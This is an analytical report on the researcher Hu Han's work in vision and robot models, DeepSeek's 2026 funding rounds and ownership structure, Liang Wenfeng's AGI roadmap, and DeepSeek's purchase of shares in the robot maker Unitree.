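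- **Distances on a logarithmic scale.** The network adjusts each comparison for how far apart the patches are. When developers move from small training images to large ones and enlarge the windows, it meets distances it has never seen. Going from windows 8 patches wide to 16 raises the greatest distance from 7 to 15, more than double. On V2's scale, log(1 + distance), the increase is only from 2.08 to 2.77.

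The logarithmic scale preserved much more accuracy when the researchers tripled the width of the windows without retraining. The original method's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 68.7%, while V2's fell from 81.8% to 79.1%. The rescaling and the cosine added at most half a percentage point to the accuracy of the smaller networks, but they allowed large networks to finish training.

The team later trained a version with 3 billion parameters, which was then the largest vision model of its kind but is small by 2026 standards. They trained it first with SimMIM and then on 70 million labelled pictures, a fortieth as many as Google had used for comparable models. It set records at the time on four tests, including a score of 63.1 on COCO, 4.4 points above the original Swin.

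### What Hu did at Tencent

Hu joined Tencent in January 2025 and succeeded Liu Wei as head of research on Hunyuan's multimodal models, according to 虎嗅网. 刘 adds, citing Hu's updated GitHub page, that Hu ran the vision-language model and robot AI teams, had been technical lead for the Hunyuan language model, and founded the speech team.

English-language reports describe Hu variously as a Tencent scientist and as head of multimodal understanding. Hu's formal title was 杰出科学家, or Distinguished Scientist, a rank that others at Tencent also held. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) gives it to Yu Dong, a speech researcher. Hu was not Tencent's chief AI scientist; Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, took that post in December 2025, according to Particle News' *Tencent Taps Tsinghua's Pang Tianyu to Lead Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Hunyuan*.

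Hu's last major project at Tencent was the closest to what Winverse is said to be doing. In April 2026 Tencent's robotics laboratory and its Hunyuan vision team published *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), which describes a family of vision-language models for robots. The contributor list names Yao as one of three sponsors, Hu as supervisor and Yongming Rao as project leader, so the paper is better evidence of Hu's ability to direct such work than of a personal technical contribution.

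The smaller model can run on a robot's own computer. It has 4 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for any one token, because it keeps separate sets for images and text. The team began with a small Hunyuan language model and copied its weights to make the image half, so that heavy training on pictures would do less damage to the model's language ability. The image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers for the rest of the model, is a ViT rather than a Swin Transformer, Hu's best-known design. The larger model has 407 billion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time.

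The team used about 625 billion tokens for the main stage of training. About 389 billion were general material, such as captions, documents and mathematics. Another 236 billion were about seeing and acting in physical space, including 62 million examples of locating objects and 36 million of estimating distance. To teach the models about movement, the team traced the position of robot arms from frame to frame in videos and reduced each path to 15 points or fewer. The models then learned to predict the path from the first frame.

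The team then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. For each round, it selected 50,000 questions that the current model answered correctly sometimes but not always, since a model learns little from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Answers could earn partial credit. For example, a predicted path scored higher the closer it was to the correct one. Finally, the team trained the small model to match the large model's choices, word by word, on answers the small model had started itself.

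Tencent tested both models on 22 public benchmarks of vision, spatial reasoning and planning. The small model came first among models of roughly its size on 16 of them. The large model averaged 67.0%, against 63.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that Gemini 4 has since replaced.

Most of that lead comes from three benchmarks that involve locating objects or free space in a scene, on which Tencent's model was ahead by 18 to 24 points. Without them, the averages are 66.9% and 66.1%. On Ego-Plan2, a test of choosing the next step in a task, Gemini scored 60.0 and Tencent's model 51.4. Robot-specific training had helped a great deal with pointing to the right place, but a general-purpose model was already at least as good at planning.

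### From pointing at a towel to moving it

In one example in the paper, the team gave the model a picture of a robot arm above a table and asked how to move a towel to the lower right corner. The model found the gripper and the towel, and worked out a path as a list of points on the picture.

A robot can't follow that list as it stands, because the points have no depth and don't specify how fast to move, how to turn the gripper or how hard to squeeze. The model also can't correct the movement many times a second if the towel slips. That requires an action expert, the smaller network that produces movements in many VLAs.

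Tencent's team added one, modelled on those in Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. They trained the combined system on 5,000 hours of recordings people made with hand-held grippers, and then on 300 to 700 demonstrations of each task by the actual two-armed robot. They trained π0 and π0.5 on the same demonstrations. Each system attempted each task 20 times, with the objects in random positions.

| Task | HY-Embodied-0.5 | π0 | π0.5 |
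|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a plug | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Stacking tableware | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Hanging up a mug | 75% | 45% | 50% |
| All 60 attempts | 80% | 62% | 73% |

Tencent's system was clearly competitive, but it succeeded in 48 of 60 attempts overall, only four more than π0.5. Its lead came entirely from the mug, where it succeeded 15 times and π0.5 succeeded 10 times. Two equally good systems would show a gap that large on the mug about one time in five. π0.5 was also a year old by then, and Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in the same month as Tencent's paper.

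The test is weak evidence of how much good vision helps a robot to move, because the systems differed in much more than their vision-language models. Tencent's system had the 5,000 hours of hand-held recordings, while π0 and π0.5 had been through Physical Intelligence's own robot training. The paper credits both the recordings and the architecture. Isolating the effect of the vision-language model would require attaching the same action expert to several such models and giving each the same recordings.

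### How much a vision record predicts

A robot that misidentifies objects will fail however well it moves, so Hu's experience in image recognition is certainly relevant. But the weak point of SayCan, RT-2 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 was movement, not vision, which is a reason for caution.

Hu's experience with scarce data may carry over better to robotics. Swin Transformer V2 needed far fewer labels than competing models, and robot developers are also short of demonstrations. But SimMIM worked because unlabelled photographs were plentiful, and there is no comparable supply of robot recordings. Videos of people are the closest substitute, but they don't record the forces or joint movements that a robot would need.

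Hu's research record fits fairly well with industry sources' account to 凤凰网科技 that Winverse works mainly on making models run faster. Much of *Swin Transformer* is about speed on real chips. For V2, the team also had to fit training on 1,536 × 1,536-pixel images into each chip's 40 gigabytes of memory, partly by computing attention in sequence instead of all at once. This work would be useful to a company that speeds up large models, regardless of who builds the robots. If Winverse instead sells complete robot control, its investors are relying more on people Hu has not yet hired, or at least not yet named.

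Hu does not have exclusive access to this kind of model at Winverse. Tencent published HY-Embodied-0.5's code and models, and has continued the series. *AIRIS* (2026), a November paper that introduces a test of how well models understand social situations on video, describes a successor, HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. The paper also covers a model for robots and self-driving cars from the phone maker Xiaomi. A start-up that offered only a vision-language model for robots would be competing with free ones.

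### The reorganisation at Tencent

Tencent was reorganizing its AI research for most of Hu's time there. In May 2025 it set up separate departments for language models and multimodal models, according to the business school IMD. 虎嗅网 reports that Hu moved later that year to Frontier, a research group inside the language model department, took charge of multimodal understanding and reported directly to Yao. Hu also did early work on world models in that group.

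Yao concentrated people and computing power on the main language models. Cheng (2026), in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, an English version of a 36Kr report, says that Tencent dissolved its AI Lab and moved the core researchers into Yao's department. Yu Dong, the lab's deputy director, had reportedly left by the end of December 2025. Tian Yonglong, another former OpenAI researcher, joined the department in early July 2026. Later that month, 36Kr reported that Hu had resigned and that Tian would take over vision-language models.

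Resources for Hu's field had become harder to justify. A researcher told 36Kr that models already recognised text, images and video with more than 85% accuracy, and that the remaining difficulty was reasoning about what they show, which depended partly on better language models. A product manager on Tencent's Yuanbao assistant said users would not pay for image recognition when free alternatives were widely available. Tencent also had less to spend than some rivals. Its capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, compared with Alibaba's 126 billion in the year to March 2026.

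A 虎嗅网 column on Liang's spending concludes that Hu's line of work had lost priority at Tencent. That is plausible, but nobody has published Hu's own reasons for leaving. Tencent had hired Tian before the resignation became public, which is equally consistent with Hu being eased out and with Hu giving notice early. Tencent was also not abandoning everything Hu wanted to do. Cheng reports that Hu's former group might turn towards world models, one of the two directions Hu chose for Winverse. If it does, Winverse will compete with Hu's old colleagues for both researchers and customers.

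### Former co-authors at DeepSeek

Other former colleagues of Hu's appear to be at DeepSeek. Zhenda Xie, first author on *SimMIM*, and Yixuan Wei both worked on Swin Transformer V2, and Wei had also worked on the original Swin paper as an intern. Both names appear again on *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper from the end of that year. Xie is its corresponding author, with a DeepSeek email address, and Wei is one of its three core contributors. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the last author.

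虎嗅网 states that this is the same Xie. For Wei, the column relies on the matching name, which is weaker evidence. A coincidence is unlikely, though, because the paper, like Swin Transformer V2, deals with values that grow out of control along a network's residual connection.

Xie and colleagues studied a newer design called *hyper-connections*, which splits the running total into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer in proportions the network learns. If each mixing slightly enlarges the values, the enlargements multiply from layer to layer. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they measured a combined enlargement factor of up to 3,000, compared with about 1 in a stable network.

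Their remedy is to require that every proportion be zero or positive, and that the proportions going into each stream add up to 1, as must those going out. Suppose that two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 70% of its value and receives 30% of the other's. The new values are 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12. Mixing alone can't increase the total, however many layers repeat it. With four streams, the method lengthened training by 6.7%. DeepSeek adopted it for its V4 models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains.

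The papers show that Xie and Wei worked on a project Hu led, and later did important work with Liang at DeepSeek on a related problem. Hu is not an author of the DeepSeek paper, and nothing in it suggests Hu was involved.

虎嗅网's columnist calls the co-authors a "bridge" between Liang and Hu and argues that Liang could learn with almost no effort how good Hu was, which would explain why DeepSeek chose Winverse. The columnist presents this as a personal opinion and quotes nobody who knows how the deal came about.

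It's a reasonable guess, since investors do ask mutual acquaintances about founders, and Liang had very well-placed ones. But a research manager with Hu's record probably has former colleagues at most of China's leading AI companies, so the connection isn't very distinctive. Swin Transformer V2 alone had six long-term interns among its authors. Liang would also have had other ways of hearing about a prizewinning researcher who had just left Tencent, a DeepSeek shareholder. Evidence that Xie or Wei had introduced the two, or that DeepSeek had passed over similar companies whose founders it didn't know, would strengthen the guess. Even then, the Swin and SimMIM papers concern images, so Xie and Wei could vouch for Hu more confidently as a vision researcher than as the head of a robot company.

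## DeepSeek's money and its plan for robots, 2023 to 2026

For almost three years DeepSeek took no outside investment. According to 虎嗅网's column on Liang Wenfeng's spending, Liang financed the company with profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer and decided in 2023 that it would not sell shares or let anyone else set a timetable for making money. The column quotes him as saying that venture capitalists manage other people's money and have to earn a return, so there was no common ground. He reportedly also hired two people to look for investments. They considered smart hardware, business software and low-altitude aviation, but bought nothing.

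High-Flyer could afford this because it already had the computers. It spent 200 million yuan on its first AI computing cluster in 2019 and 1 billion yuan on a second in 2021, which made it one of the few Chinese companies with about 10,000 AI chips. In 2025 the fund returned 56.6% and had revenue of more than 5 billion yuan.

### What changed in 2026

The hedge fund High-Flyer could no longer cover the cost of computing. In May 2026 Liang spoke online with prospective investors for about four hours, and a record of the meeting leaked in July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the record. In it, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang says the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese models use tens of billions. Liang estimates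 that training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting the research beforehand, and says even 50 billion yuan would not pay for it. That sum is about ten times High-Flyer's revenue for 2025.

These numbers are Liang's own estimates from a sales meeting, and the record of that meeting is unconfirmed. But DeepSeek's later plans also suggest a shortage of computing power. *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in August DeepSeek intended to spend part of its next funding round on its own data centres, including a large one in Inner Mongolia.

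DeepSeek was also losing researchers. Its technical report on V4, from April, lists almost 300 contributors and marks ten as having left. According to 虎嗅网, the ten had worked on base models, reasoning, text recognition and multimodal models, and rivals that hired DeepSeek researchers included Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Baidu. Ten is a small share of 300, and Liang says in the record that turnover is lower than at other companies. But DeepSeek was small, with about 300 employees in September, when it announced that it would hire 150 more, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (2026).

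Outside investment helps a company keep its staff because it puts a price on their share options. Nobody outside DeepSeek had valued its employees' options before the first round. Liang calls a stable team the company's only core interest and says the new funding has greatly reduced the risk of losing it. DeepSeek also asked investors to promise not to recruit its employees or encourage them to found competitors, according to GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026). This condition is better evidence than the ten names that DeepSeek worried about departures, since a company seldom adds such a condition without a reason.

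The evidence on competition is more mixed. Two Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed their shares in January and could raise money from the public. Zhipu's market value was $95 billion in mid-June, well above DeepSeek's value of about $59 billion after its first funding round (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). 虎嗅网 cites a report that Liang had acknowledged a gap between DeepSeek and GPT-6 in some abilities. He said this in the autumn, so it can't explain the decision to raise money in the spring, but it might help explain the interest in robots.

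Sales could not have covered the difference. DeepSeek's revenue had reached $70 million as of July, ten times the 2025 level, according to The Information. The same site had reported that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first round, in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026).

### Two rounds in five months

DeepSeek completed its first round on 16 June 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek首轮融资完成，传梁文锋砸200亿“一票独大”* (2026), whose reporter checked the news. Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital each contributed about 3 billion, and two smaller investment firms 1.5 billion each. A national AI fund added about 0.98 billion, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). These sums total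 50.98 billion yuan, in line with the reported 51 billion.

Reporters disagreed more about the valuation. Yicai put it at about 330 billion yuan after the investment, and Jiang's source put it at 400 billion. A figure of 367.5 billion before the investment also circulated, which would make it 418.5 billion afterward. Liang's 20 billion yuan therefore bought between 4.8% and 6.1% of the company.

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks. It first sought at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the investment. According to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, it then told some investors it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was annoyed by online reports of the May meeting. By 6 August the talks had resumed, and the sum kept growing.

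| Date of report | Round | Sum | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | First | About 51 billion yuan | 330 to 420 billion yuan, after the investment | Unnamed sources |
| July | Second | At least 10 billion yuan | At least 480 billion yuan, before | Unnamed sources |
| 6 August | Second | Close to $8 billion (about 54 billion yuan) | About 500 billion yuan | Unnamed sources |
| 6 October | Second | At least 80 billion yuan | Not given | Unnamed sources |
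| 30 October | Second | 105.5 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan, after | Unnamed sources |
| 17 November | Second | Not recorded | Not recorded | Company register: 31 new investors, whose partnership holds 17.265% |

Only the last row is official. 钛媒体 dates the registration to 17 November. The registration lists the investors and their shares but not what they paid. DeepSeek had not disclosed any details as of 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

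The October figures can still be checked against the register. They imply that the new investors bought 17.1% of the company (105.5 ÷ 615.5). According to 凤凰网科技, DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million, so new shares make up 17.4% of the total. The two percentages are close, and the press had the figures more than two weeks before the registration. This supports the ratio but not the amounts, since 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 292 billion would also give 17.1%.

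The total raised can be estimated from Tencent's holding. Tencent owns 9.5653% of the partnership through which the new investors hold their shares. If it paid 10 billion yuan, as the Chinese press reported, the whole partnership raised 104.5 billion. About 0.9% of the new capital is registered outside the partnership and would have cost about 1 billion more at the same price, which brings the total to 105.5 billion. CATL's three funds hold exactly the same share as Tencent and also reportedly paid 10 billion. The reports are therefore consistent with the register and with each other, though Tencent's payment is not on the register.

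### Who controls the company

In both rounds, outside investors put large sums into partnerships managed by a company that is 99% owned by Liang, and they have no votes in DeepSeek. The exception was the national AI fund in the first round. According to 凤凰网科技, Liang still holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly.

DeepSeek could largely dictate these terms. People involved told 科创板日报 (in an article carried by 凤凰网科技) that DeepSeek refused almost all of investors' requests for better conditions without discussion and gave them little information about the company. DeepSeek also vetted the investors behind the funds and turned some away. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a partnership.

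Tencent invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek over the two rounds, which probably gave it about 4% of the company. With a stake that small and no votes, Tencent could not have stopped DeepSeek from backing a scientist who had just left Tencent.

Long-Z, the other investor that Bloomberg named in the Winverse deal, is also on the register. It holds 2.87% of the partnership, which would have cost about 3 billion yuan. So Long-Z was buying into DeepSeek at around the time it committed money to Winverse. This makes its decision to invest alongside DeepSeek weaker evidence that it judged Hu Han's company independently.

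### The listing and the uses of the money

DeepSeek plans to list its shares in mainland China in 2027, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), which draws on foreign news reports from July. The company planned to finish its accounts by the end of December and apply in late 2026 or early 2027. In June, the Shanghai Stock Exchange had published guidance for AI model developers that want to list on its technology board, the STAR Market. Developers don't have to be profitable, but they must have released at least one large model that is widely used.

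In September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare the listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). A source later confirmed this to 每日经济新闻. An arm of the bank holds 7.65% of the second-round partnership, a stake that would have cost about 8 billion yuan. DeepSeek's first chief financial officer, the former venture capitalist Yan Wentao, also started in September. The company has not announced a listing.

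The reported uses of the money are mainly data centres, chips, model development and staff. They do not include robots, although DeepSeek had bought its Unitree shares in August. But 虎嗅网 says the extra money could let DeepSeek invest in younger companies and develop technology with them.

If DeepSeek invested between $10 million and $72 million in Winverse, as in the two cases worked out earlier, it would spend 68 million to 486 million yuan, or 0.06% to 0.46% of the second round. An investment this small does not show that Liang has changed the company's priorities.

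### Liang's roadmap

Liang did have a plan for robots, but they came last. In the record of the May meeting, Liang describes the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, as a staircase on which each step makes use of the ones before:

1. **Language models**, which learn from text.
2. **Chain of thought**, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Liang calls this the step of 2025.
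3. **Agents**, which carry out tasks of many steps. This is the step of 2026.
4. **Continual learning**, in which a model goes on learning while it works.
5. **Self-improvement**, in which a model develops its own successor.
6. **Embodied AI**, which would do housework and look after old people.

Liang explains continual learning by comparing a model with a new employee. After two months at a company, the employee knows whom the boss means by "young Wang" and can fetch him. A model has to be told every time who Wang is, what he does and where to find him. Liang considers continual learning the main obstacle after agents and says nobody has found a method that works well. Self-improvement would follow gradually from continual learning.

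Robots come last because, Liang says, starting with them would be hard work, whereas a model that could already improve itself would do most of the development. When an investor asks whether AI must eventually enter the physical world, Liang answers that DeepSeek will probably end up working on robots, because people's ordinary needs, such as food, clothing and housing, don't involve computers.

The argument depends on robots becoming easier to develop as general-purpose models improve. Models that write code and analyse experiments could help robot researchers, but they would not by themselves make robot recordings less scarce. A company that waited would also have no robots collecting recordings in the meantime. Liang does not discuss this objection in the record.

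World models, which Hu named as one of Winverse's directions, are not on the staircase. Liang says they have little to do with raising the limits of intelligence and that DeepSeek will not work on them, or on 3D or video generation. When asked about this, Liang says the claim applies to the present stage and that people use the term "world model" for many different things. Liang also says DeepSeek would be glad to help others who work on such topics if it has time.

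In May, then, Liang wanted to leave one of Hu's two subjects until last and the other to somebody else. Backing Winverse would fit that plan, since Hu's team would do the hard work. It could also mean that Liang had changed the order by October. 虎嗅网's columnist prefers the second explanation and writes that Liang went from calling the robot industry "too early" to investing in it within three months. But the phrase "too early" does not appear in the circulated record, and May to October is five months.

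### How reliable the record is

The meeting took place, and the general message of the record is probably accurate. On 22 May, two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors AGI research would come before business. In June a source told Jiang that, at the online meeting, Liang had said DeepSeek was interested only in work that makes models more intelligent. DeepSeek's reaction also supports the record, since Liang would have had less reason to suspend a funding round over an invented conversation. However, Bloomberg could not verify the text, and DeepSeek did not reply to its questions.

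The exact wording is less trustworthy. The Chinese text reads like speech recognition output, with broken sentences and garbled names. One investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MILES", which are probably Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an English translation of the questions and answers, explains "MILES" as a DeepSeek training system, but it makes little sense to ask about DeepSeek catching up with its own system. There is also more than one version. The newsletter Sinocism (2026) translated a text that a Chinese technology account had compiled from over three hours of the meeting and lightly edited.

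In one doubtful passage of the record, an investor asks why continual learning should come before "general intelligence", and Liang replies that building general intelligence by hand would be tiring and would need a great deal of data and labour. Elsewhere in the record, general intelligence is the goal of all the steps Liang describes, and Liang complains of toil only when discussing embodied AI. The speakers may well have said "embodied intelligence" here. If so, Liang objected to starting with robots partly because of the shortage of data that other robot developers face. This remains a guess without the recording.

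The order of the steps is safer than any single phrase, because Liang repeats it several times and gives reasons for it.

### Research on images, but not on movement

DeepSeek had published a fair amount of work on images by autumn 2026. Its first vision-language model, DeepSeek-VL, came out in March 2024 in versions with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It could answer questions about photographs, diagrams and documents. DeepSeek-VL2, released in December 2024, could also find an object from a description and give the coordinates of a box around it, a skill that Hu's team at Tencent later trained heavily for robots. Janus-Pro, released in January 2025, could both interpret and generate pictures.

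DeepSeek-OCR, from October 2025, tested whether a model could store long texts in fewer tokens if they were turned into pictures of pages. The aim was to make models cheaper to run. When each image token replaced up to ten text tokens, the model read back about 97% of the text correctly. Accuracy fell to about 60% when each image token replaced twenty.

Some of the people behind this research had left DeepSeek. 虎嗅网 reports that Ruan Chong, a senior author on DeepSeek-VL and Janus-Pro, joined the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, and that Wei Haoran, the first author on DeepSeek-OCR, went to Baidu. Zhenda Xie, Hu's former co-author, also worked on DeepSeek-VL and Janus-Pro and was still at DeepSeek at the end of 2025. Having lost experienced vision researchers, DeepSeek had an obvious use for access to someone like Hu.

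In the record, however, Liang compares images to web search, saying that a product needs them but that they do not make a model more intelligent. Liang also says later versions of V4 will be able to process images directly.

None of this work involved a robot. DeepSeek had not published a collection of robot recordings, a model that outputs movements or a test on a real arm. VL2's box around a cup is only a position on a picture, like the path that Tencent's model marked out for a towel, and a robot would need an action expert to act on it. The editorial summary above 虎嗅网's column mistakenly credits DeepSeek with a 40% success rate on a robot control task. In the column itself, that figure is for Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model.

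## August 2026: DeepSeek buys shares in the robot maker Unitree

DeepSeek made its first known move into robotics in August 2026, when it paid about 140.8 million yuan ($20.8 million) for 933,399 shares in the robot maker Unitree as it listed on Shanghai's STAR Market. The two companies, both based in Hangzhou, also signed a memorandum on joint research.

### Unitree's business

Unitree is best known for four-legged robots and humanoids, but it also makes robot arms and hands. It sells to consumers, researchers and industrial users. *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026), from the car-industry news site Gasgoo, describes Unitree as the first humanoid robot company on China's domestic stock market.

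Unitree's listing announcement, printed in 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, on 7 August, put the issue price at 150.80 yuan a share. That price valued the whole company at 60.993 billion yuan, or 35.89 times its 2025 revenue, so revenue was about 1.70 billion yuan (60.993 ÷ 35.89). The same method gives a profit of about 590 million yuan without one-off items and 280 million with them.

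The announcement compares Unitree with two robot makers listed in Hong Kong, neither of which made a profit:

| Company | 2025 revenue | Market value, early August | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 1.70 billion yuan | 60.99 billion yuan | 35.89 |
| UBTech | 2.00 billion yuan | 38.76 billion yuan | 19.37 |
| Dobot | 0.49 billion yuan | 9.90 billion yuan | 20.12 |

So DeepSeek paid almost twice as much per yuan of sales as investors were paying for UBTech or Dobot. Unitree's profits justify some of the difference, but the announcement includes a warning to buyers that the share price could fall.

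Sales kept growing after the listing. Third-quarter revenue was 665 million yuan, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 中财网's *宇树科技-W 加码具身模型换长期龙头地位* (2026). Profit fell by 18% to 113 million yuan. Analysts cited by the site attribute the fall to deliberate price cuts and higher spending on robot models. Research spending rose to 127 million yuan, three and a half times the level a year earlier.

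### How a strategic placement works

A company that lists in Shanghai can reserve some of its new shares for investors it has chosen, which is called a *strategic placement*. Unitree issued 40,446,434 new shares, a tenth of its total after the issue, and reserved 8,089,286 of them (20%) for these investors. Institutions and the public could apply for the rest.

The placement went as follows:

1. Unitree and CITIC Securities, which ran the sale, chose the investors. Each signed an agreement to spend a certain sum.
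2. The investors paid that money by 5 August, before anyone had set a price, according to the timetable in 中国证券报.
3. On the same day, institutions submitted bids stating how many shares they wanted and at what price.
4. On 6 August Unitree and CITIC Securities used those bids to set the price at 150.80 yuan and fixed each strategic investor's allotment. They had until 14 August to refund any money left over.
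5. Institutions and the public applied for their shares on 10 August, and trading began on 19 August.

A reserved place was valuable because the shares were scarce. Institutions submitted valid bids for about 2,618 times as many shares as the sale had initially set aside for them. Most could expect a tiny fraction of what they asked for, while a strategic investor knew it would get a substantial block.

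In return, strategic investors can't sell their shares immediately. Most of those in Unitree's placement had to keep their shares for 12 months, and CITIC Securities' investment arm had to keep its shares for 24. DeepSeek agreed to keep its shares for 36 months from the listing, until August 2029. Only one other investor, a fund for Unitree employees, accepted the same term. A company linked to Tencent must also keep its shares for 36 months, but that period began when Tencent first bought Unitree shares, and it must last at least 12 months after the listing.

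The allotment notice in 中国证券报 records DeepSeek's undertaking but gives no reason for it. Unitree may have asked for a longer commitment, or DeepSeek may have offered one to show it was serious about working together. Either way, DeepSeek gave up the chance of a quick profit, so the purchase looks less like a short-term trade.

The sum is probably a poor measure of DeepSeek's enthusiasm, because Unitree seems to have offered its outside investors roughly equal numbers of shares. China's national social security fund received 933,402 shares across three portfolios, only three more than DeepSeek. Investment arms of the oil company CNPC, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom each received 903,290, as did the company linked to Tencent.

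### How much of Unitree DeepSeek owns

DeepSeek owns about 0.23% of Unitree. It bought 2.31% of the stock issued in the listing, and that stock was a tenth of the company. Reports that DeepSeek owns about 2% of Unitree are wrong because that figure is its share of the new stock, not of the whole company.

The calculation needs only the number of shares in each group:

| DeepSeek's 933,399 shares as a part of | Total shares | Percentage |
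|---|---|---|
| The strategic placement | 8,089,286 | 11.54% |
| All the shares issued in the listing | 40,446,434 | 2.31% |
| The whole company | 404,464,340 | 0.23% |

Company records cited by 刘 also show a stake of 0.2308%. The share price supports that figure, because at 150.80 yuan a share, 2.31% of the company would have cost about 1.4 billion yuan, ten times what DeepSeek paid.

Dina makes a different mistake, describing the 2.31% as a share of the strategic placement. DeepSeek actually received more than a ninth of the placement. TechNode correctly puts the cost at about 141 million yuan, but its figure of 933,900 shares is probably an error.

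A 0.23% stake gives DeepSeek practically no influence over Unitree. Unitree also has a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others.

### What the shares are worth

Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the issue price, and closed at 845 yuan. By 24 August they had fallen to 603.08 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (2026). The next day, Dina reported that the slump had raised fears of a bubble (*China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%*, 2026).

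Unitree's share price recovered in the autumn. It briefly reached 809 yuan on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026), and stood at 818.25 yuan on the afternoon of 30 November, according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026). The Chinese government announced export controls on some items related to legged robots that day. By midday on 1 December the shares had fallen 7.87% to 747.12 yuan. Some analysts linked the fall to the controls, 林 reports in *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？* (2026).

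DeepSeek's paper gain is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the market price and 150.80 yuan:

| Date | Share price | Value of DeepSeek's shares | Paper gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 150.80 yuan | 140.8 million yuan | None |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 yuan | 1,026.7 million yuan | 886.0 million yuan |
| 19 August, close | 845 yuan | 788.7 million yuan | 648.0 million yuan |
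| 24 August, close | 603.08 yuan | 562.9 million yuan | 422.2 million yuan |
| 30 November, afternoon | 818.25 yuan | 763.8 million yuan | 623.0 million yuan |
| 1 December, midday | 747.12 yuan | 697.4 million yuan | 556.6 million yuan |

On 1 December, DeepSeek's Unitree shares were worth almost five times what it had paid. In October henry joked that Liang Wenfeng might want to win back what DeepSeek had "lost" on Unitree. The shares had dropped a long way since their first morning of trading, but DeepSeek had bought them at a much lower price. 林 writes that before the December fall the shares had doubled from their low, which puts the low at roughly 400 yuan. Even then, DeepSeek's shares would have been worth more than two and a half times what it had paid.

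The gain of 556.6 million yuan is larger than both earlier estimates of DeepSeek's investment in Winverse, the higher of which was 486 million yuan. But DeepSeek can't use the gain to pay for that investment because it can't sell the shares until 2029.

The market price is also an unreliable guide to what the shares will sell for then. Strategic investors couldn't sell at first, and institutions had to hold a tenth of their allotments for six months. That left about 30 million shares, or 7.4% of the company, to trade when the market opened. Buyers and sellers of these shares set the price for all the rest, and 85% of the tradable shares changed hands on the first day. At 747.12 yuan a share, Unitree was worth about 178 times its 2025 revenue.

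### The memorandum

The memorandum covers joint research on large models and robot technology. According to henry, the two companies also agreed to give each other priority when buying robots and services such as model training, provided the terms are equal. The memorandum would still let DeepSeek buy comparable robots from another maker at a lower price.

Companies generally use a memorandum to record their intentions and leave firm obligations to later contracts. Some clauses, such as confidentiality, may be binding, and a court would look at the wording as well as the title. But a promise to prefer a partner on equal terms is hard to break. No reported term commits DeepSeek to buy robots, or either company to a budget, a number of researchers or a deadline.

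The listing also gave the companies a reason to sign a memorandum. Under the placement rules, DeepSeek qualified as a large company with a strategic partnership with Unitree or a "long-term vision" of cooperation. CITIC Securities and a law firm had to check the investors' eligibility and publish their findings. A memorandum is a convenient way to document such a relationship, so the companies might well have signed one even if they had few detailed plans.

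Unitree's criteria for choosing investors show an interest in AI developers. Unitree says a leading developer of large models could help robots understand complicated scenes and cope with unfamiliar ones. Other criteria favour companies that could buy robots, test them at work or introduce Unitree to customers, and these fit the oil, power and telecoms investors better.

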